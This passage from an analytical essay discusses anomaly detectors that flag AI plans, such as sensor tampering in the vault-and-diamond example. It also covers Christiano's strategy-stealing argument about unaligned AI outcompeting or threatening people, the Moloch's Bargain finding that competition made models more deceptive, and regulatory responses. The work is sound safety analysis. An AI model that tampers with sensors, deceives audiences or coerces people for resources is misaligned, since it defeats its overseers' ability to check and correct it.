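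It would not help the vault's owner, whose intentions were never in doubt, because the danger there is in the plan. A weaker AI would be safer only if it were less able or less likely to tamper, and it may not be. It might be unable to protect the diamond but still able to put a screen in front of a camera. The owner needs some other reason to trust it, such as a long record on similar tasks or plans simple enough for people to follow.

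People can also make the plan themselves. The owner can bolt the door and hire guards, and the town can keep a crew that knows how to run the pumps by hand. Nobody then has to understand the plan that the detector flagged. The town does have to pay the crew and have it practice regularly before anything goes wrong. That may be enough for upkeep, since people ran water supplies long before AI. Human planning is less promising against a robber whom no human guard could stop.

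A trusted fallback can therefore recover much of the usefulness lost by rejecting flagged plans, as long as the task is within its abilities, and no one still has to understand those plans. The hardest cases are those where only the stronger system's unfamiliar plan would work.

### Examining the flagged plan

The remaining option is to find out whether the flagged plan is safe. Some developers already slow down to check suspicious requests. OpenAI tells some users that a cybersecurity or biology request needs additional safety checks, which can take longer, and offers them a faster model that may be less capable. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, which may occasionally affect legitimate defensive work.

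A flag is useful in this way only if a closer look can settle the question. Suppose a company consists entirely of AIs, and its owner wants a profit without fraud or unauthorised data centres. An auditor checks the company's work but could miss a well-forged document. The owner first has people monitor a few projects in great detail to make sure that nobody fooled the auditor, and these projects become the trusted set. If a model later predicts, for an abnormal reason, that the auditor will approve a project, the detector flags the project and the owner pays for a much deeper audit.

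Reserving deep audits for flagged projects saves money when flags are rare. If a routine audit costs 1 and a deep one costs 100, auditing every project deeply costs 100 per project. Giving every project a routine audit and only flagged ones a deep audit lowers the average to 3 if the detector flags 2% of projects, but only to 61 if it flags 60%. If an overseer's most valuable projects are usually flagged, the overseer also has to wait for a deep audit before starting most of them.

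The wait matters more in the vault. In the example with 10,000 plans, on the night when familiar defences fail, the detector flags 8,910 tampering plans and 810 honest new ones that would work. Suppose a deep audit clears every honest plan and wrongly clears 1% of the tampering plans. If the owner audits the flagged plans in random order, she will need about 11 audits on average to clear one, and there is a 10% chance that it involves tampering. If each audit takes a day, that is too late to stop the robber.

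### Using the result of an audit

Once an audit has cleared a plan, the overseer can add the case to the trusted set so that the detector treats similar plans as normal. How quickly this works depends on the detector. Xu's list of good mechanisms needs only one verified case. But if an auditor wrongly clears one case of tampering, the detector will let that kind of tampering through from then on.

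Christiano's test is slower and less sensitive to mistakes, because a mechanism's share of the trusted set has to exceed ε. With a million trusted cases and ε at 0.001, the owner would have to add about 1,000 verified cases of a new defence before the detector let it through. A single clearance would therefore have little effect, whether it was correct or mistaken. The owner could run a thousand variations of the defence through the predictor without waiting for a thousand robberies, although someone would still have to verify each one.

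If the audit finds that the plan was harmful, the overseer can retrain the model. Xu told Filan that what happens after a flag is "a bit confusing", but that he usually imagines taking the system offline and training it not to repeat the bad behaviour. That requires knowing the behaviour was bad. An overseer who trained the model against every flagged plan without checking would teach it to avoid new defences as well as tampering.

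The changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards show that blocked work is easiest to recover when people can recognise it as harmless. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments and retrained the classifier. The requests it stopped blocking were largely of this kind, such as questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons. Drug development stayed blocked because harmless and harmful research can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Experts understand these steps well, but the steps alone do not show what somebody intends to do with the result.

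In other cases, nobody understands the steps. If even a deep audit cannot establish whether the company's AIs committed fraud, the owner has to restrict the trusted set to simpler projects and treat the flagged ones as harmful, which amounts to rejecting them after the extra work of an audit. In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano thought it might be acceptable to handle deceptive alignment by flagging unfamiliar situations and then applying oversight to them, but he considered it absolutely necessary that a method for eliciting latent knowledge work in unfamiliar situations by itself. The vault's owner wanted a detector because ordinary oversight was not enough, so sending the flagged plan back for more ordinary oversight may not solve the problem.

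An overseer might be able to get help working out why a plan is safe. Westover suggests getting explanations of a network's behaviour from an untrusted AI or untrusted people, provided that someone can reliably check the explanations. When a plan is flagged, the overseer could similarly ask the AI to prove that the diamond will stay in the vault. But Westover doubts that checking an explanation is necessarily easier than producing one, because someone else's explanation might contain subtle backdoors. The overseer would also need to define precisely what it means for the diamond to be safe, which is close to the problem the detector was supposed to solve.

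So only an audit, which requires somebody to judge the flagged plan, can recover the plan's full value. Overseers can reduce this burden by using a weaker plan during the audit. Suppose the flagged plan is worth 1 a day, the weaker one is worth 0.7, and the audit takes ten days. Over 100 days, the owner gets 97 if the audit clears the plan, compared with 70 without an audit. This works for pumps that run every day, but not for a single robbery tonight, because the audit would finish too late.

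The owner could imagine possible robberies and audit defences against them in advance, so that the trusted set would already contain good responses to many threats. It would still lack a response to a threat that nobody had imagined, and a defence that no auditor can judge tonight may have been just as hard to judge a year ago.

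## What happens to those who refuse when their rivals do not?

The owner has to give up every plan that her detector flags, and she can judge the outcome only through her sensors. The robber has no detector, so he can use any plan that gets him the diamond, and he can check whether it worked by looking in his bag. Companies and governments that reject flagged actions could face rivals with the same advantages.

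### A strategy that nobody can recognise

Christiano has described a general version of this problem, which starts with an AI's ability to learn things that people can't check. Suppose somebody trains a model to predict what Alice will say. They can check its predictions by listening to her. The model may do well because it has worked out what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check that, and a model that predicts her words won't necessarily describe her thoughts. Christiano calls information inaccessible if people can't check it themselves and can't get it from a model trained on things they can check.

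His argument for why this is dangerous has four steps:

1. People care about inaccessible facts. They want to be safe, for example, and cameras that show them as safe are no substitute.
2. Ignoring these facts is a competitive disadvantage. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option scores better on some easily measured target. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would use up its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators.
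3. Some AI systems will be able to use inaccessible facts to pursue ambitious long-term goals.
4. If those goals conflict with what people want, such systems could outcompete people and take most of the world's resources.

A dangerous AI could have any goal that is easy to check, such as making paperclips, which it can count. But people need to be able to judge one particular thing, whether their lives are going well, and that may be among the hardest things to measure.

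Suppose an AI could use a strategy, A, to bring about some arbitrary outcome, such as a world full of paperclips. Christiano asks whether there is always a matching strategy, A*, that would help people get what they want in the long run without putting them at a disadvantage in the short run. If A is to build factories quickly and then use them to make paperclips, A* might be to build the same factories and leave people in control of them. If every A has an A*, people who use AI on their own behalf need not lose to an AI pursuing a different outcome.

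However, people also have to recognise A*. They may be able to check that A leads to paperclips but not that A* leads to human flourishing. A* is then of little use to them, because they can't tell it from a plan that only looks good. Christiano saw two possible solutions: making sure that nobody acts on facts like "A leads to paperclips", or finding a way to learn facts like "A* leads to human flourishing".

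Mechanistic anomaly detection attempts the second, but the detector may also flag A*. In the nanobot battle, A is the robber's swarm and A* is the swarm that the owner's AI builds. If the detector flags A*, the owner loses the diamond even though her AI had found a good answer.

Suppose a good answer exists for 95% of the strategies that rivals might use, the AI finds it 90% of the time, and the detector passes 40% of the answers it finds. The owner can then respond to only about 34% of those strategies. A more capable AI that always found the answer would raise this to 38%, because the detector would still flag 60% of its answers.

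### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) considers what would follow if people could always find and use A*. In its example, unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, had argued that people should then end up with 99% of the influence over the future. Her argument divides people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, all 100 parties are in the same position, so each should end up with about 1% of the influence.

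This only works if people can copy what the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means they can decide later how to use the influence, which matters because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. For example, if the AI gets rich through an investment, the group can make the same investment and keep the profits.

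The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Rejecting flagged actions breaks the symmetry in Taylor's argument, because the 99 groups each have as many resources as the AI but can't use all its strategies. This might not matter for a long time. In the earlier growth example, an actor who always took the best action grew by 20% a year, and one who rejected flagged actions grew by 16.4%. At those rates, an AI that started with 1% of resources would need about 150 years to catch up with everyone else combined. If the AI doubled its resources every year while people's grew by 50%, it would need only 16 years. And if one flagged action, such as seizing control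 of the other side's weapons, could settle the contest, growth rates would hardly matter.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers the failure to align AI the most important. If every very capable AI would work to make paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. A detector that flags the best plans causes a milder form of the same problem, because people have an AI that could help them but can't safely use much of what it proposes.

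Several of the other failures involve strategies that careful people can't copy:

- A reckless actor can take risks that a cautious one would not. Christiano thought this probably wasn't a big deal where the risk was human extinction, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident.
- An AI with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't usefully make the same threat.
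- People depend on food and functioning ecosystems, so an AI can threaten them with an engineered plague that would do it no harm.
- An AI might spend everything on influencing the future while people spent only a tenth of what they had. It could then turn 1% of the resources into roughly 10% of the influence.

Copying also favours the majority. An AI or a group can gain influence by working with others who share its values, but a rival with rarer values has fewer potential partners. The assumption is therefore most reassuring when careful actors hold most of the resources, and less so when most developers take flagged actions.

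Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. He also pointed out that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it, though its members would have to act together to do so.

### How a safe system can lead to harm

The Alignment Research Center warned that large competitiveness problems "may be catastrophic without coordination." The warning was about debate and amplification, but an overseer who rejects most of the powerful actions also ends up with a safe but weak system.

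A weak system can be harmless and still contribute to a bad outcome, because people can use other systems instead. Customers may move to a more capable product, governments may prefer the system that would win a war, and developers may lower their standards to keep up.

Suppose ten companies each serve a tenth of the market, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 9.6%. If one company starts rejecting every flagged action and its own risk falls to zero, that chance falls to 8.6%. But if all its customers leave for the other nine companies, whose risks grow in proportion to their use, the chance returns to 9.6% and the public is no safer than before.

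A company might foresee all this and still take the flagged actions. Suppose each of two companies has a flagged action that would earn it 3. Each action also does an average harm of 4, which falls equally on the two companies. The table shows the result for one of them:

| | The other company rejects its action | The other company takes its action |
|---|---|---|
| This company rejects its action | 0 | −2 |
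| This company takes its action | +1 | −1 |

Each company is better off by 1 if it takes its action, whatever the other does. So both take their actions and end up at −1, when they could both have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misjudged its own interests, and better estimates of the risk would not change what either does.

### When a handicap may not matter

A careful actor that starts ahead can grow more slowly than its rival and still stay ahead for a while. If it grows 16.4% a year and its rival grows 20%, a lead equal to one year of the rival's growth would last about six years. That might be long enough to build a better detector or agree on common rules.

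Rivals may also be harmed by their own failures. Suppose each flagged action has a 1% chance of ruining whoever takes it. A rival that takes 300 of them has only about a 5% chance of surviving, so a slower but careful actor would outlast nearly all its competitors. But if there are 20 such rivals, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives, and the careful actor must then compete with a survivor that has grown faster. The argument also depends on who is harmed. A rival whose mistakes harm only the public can carry on, and a catastrophe that harms everyone would not spare the careful actor.

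The strongest reason to expect a small handicap to be bearable is that AI's abilities may not be what limits its users. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will, even though they expect the technology to keep improving quickly. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

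Their argument is about AI's effects in general, but it also applies to a laboratory that rejects flagged drug designs. Suppose this laboratory takes a year to find a drug that a less careful rival finds in six months. If trials take 7 years, the careful laboratory needs 8 years in total and its rival 7.5, so the careful one takes only 7% longer. But Kapoor and his co-authors also want to make drug testing faster, which would make the same six-month delay matter more. If reforms cut trials to 1 year, the careful laboratory would need 2 years and its rival 1.5, so the careful one would take 33% longer.

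*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in some fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. If buyers and regulators in those fields already turn down systems whose safety they can't establish, a developer loses few sales by rejecting unfamiliar actions.

Slow institutions protect a careful actor only when its rivals need those institutions' cooperation. A drug company needs approval to sell its product, but a robber doesn't, and someone who breaks into computer networks or trades on fast-moving markets may not have to wait for anyone either.

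Careful actors might instead use many redundant sensors and get AI systems to help work out how each might fail, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests. AI systems that use uninterpretable predictors would then be competing against all other AI systems, rather than against unaided humans. But ARC found it frightening to imagine a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power stopped them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could upset that balance.

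### Does competition reward the wrong actions?

How much a careful actor loses also depends on how much its rivals gain by behaving badly. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each said what they thought of the messages and picked one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One taught a model to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning behind them, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items in each task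 for false claims and other harms.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Nobody bought anything, however. The first figure means that simulated shoppers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's 56.3% of the time, when an equally good pitch would have won 50%. The two figures also come from different training methods:

| Llama's sales pitches | Share of contests won against the original model | Share of pitches that misrepresent the product |
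|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 2.28% |
| Trained on winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Also trained on the audience's thoughts | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024. These rates are averages over three runs of the checker. In two of those runs, the rate was 2.54% before and after training, so the evidence that this model became more deceptive is weak.

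The largest effect was on social media. Training on the audience's thoughts raised the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the trained model's posts won 57.5% of contests. Some of the disinformation was subtle. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. But the same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across the experiment, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

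El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by characteristics such as age and income instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So competition can make models behave worse, but the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm.

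The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This doesn't show that they were responding to false claims. El and Zou also suggest that real users might punish fabrication, since they have outside knowledge to draw on. For example, a shopper can return a phone case that was described as silicone but turns out to be plastic.

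How much a competitor loses by staying honest depends on how much of the advantage came from deception. In the sales task, deception can't have contributed very much. Suppose a seller uses the model in the last row of the table but replaces the 2.60% of pitches that misrepresent the product with ones that win half the time. Even if every discarded pitch would have won, the seller's win rate falls by only 1.3 percentage points, from 55.9% to 54.6%, so the seller keeps at least 78% of the advantage. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at least 68%.

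These figures assume that the checker found every misleading message and that the seller discards nothing else. A detector that also flagged the most original honest pitches could put the seller at a much greater disadvantage. The experiment therefore suggests that competitors can give up deception and remain competitive when most good actions are honest and people can recognise them. It doesn't test the harder case where most of the powerful actions are flagged.

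### What would make rejection affordable?

In the example with two companies, each takes its flagged action because half the harm falls on the other. If the law made each company pay for all the harm it caused, the action would earn 3 and cost 4, and neither company would take it.

But a company can't pay more in liability than it owns. If the average harm of 4 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 400, a company worth 100 risks an average loss of only 1, so the action is still worth taking for the company. Liability also requires someone to notice the harm, and after successful sensor tampering, the records that a court would examine may show that everything went well.

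A rule that required everyone to reject flagged actions would remove the advantage of taking them. But a company could comply by installing a detector that never flags anything. Regulators would need to set standards for the detector and its trusted set, perhaps by testing whether the detector catches tampering they have planted. A strict standard would make everyone reject honest actions that the detector flags, so society could lose valuable medicines or defences even if no company fell behind another.

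Companies could also make an agreement with each other. Both would prefer 0 to −1, but each could get +1 by cheating while the other complied, so they would need a way to check on each other. The agreement might not have to last forever. One reader of Christiano's argument about inaccessible information thought that safety probably always reduces performance somewhat, and hoped instead for a period in which aligned superhuman AI was in use and dangerous AI was not. People could use that time to build defences.

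The EU's AI Act is the closest measure now in place to a rule that binds all competitors. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, so a provider can't simply ignore the law and take European customers from a more careful rival.

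The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but not to use an anomaly detector or reject what one flags. If the Commission kept a dangerous model off the market, it would block everything the model does, which is closer to refusal than to rejection. Fines alone might not change a company's behaviour. If rejecting flagged actions would cut its turnover by 18%, a 3% fine would be cheaper, although losing the whole European market might not be. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where the pressure to match a rival may be greatest.

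In the United States, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to protections against unintended system access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

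Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules for now. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

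| | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who it covers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Six companies |
| Who checks | The European Commission | The companies, their boards and outside auditors |
| Penalties | Fines and limits on market access | None in law |
| Duty to reject flagged actions | No | None reported |

Under the accord's reported terms, a company could detect an anomaly, record it for the auditors and take the action anyway. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could change this by specifying what must happen after a flag. Independent audits could also help limit cheating if auditors checked how each company responded to flags and its competitors could see the results. But companies outside the accord, including every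 Chinese developer, could still take the flagged actions.

Even a binding rule with no exemptions would restrain only those who obey it. The robber has already decided to break the law, and requiring the owner to reject flagged defences would make the robbery easier.
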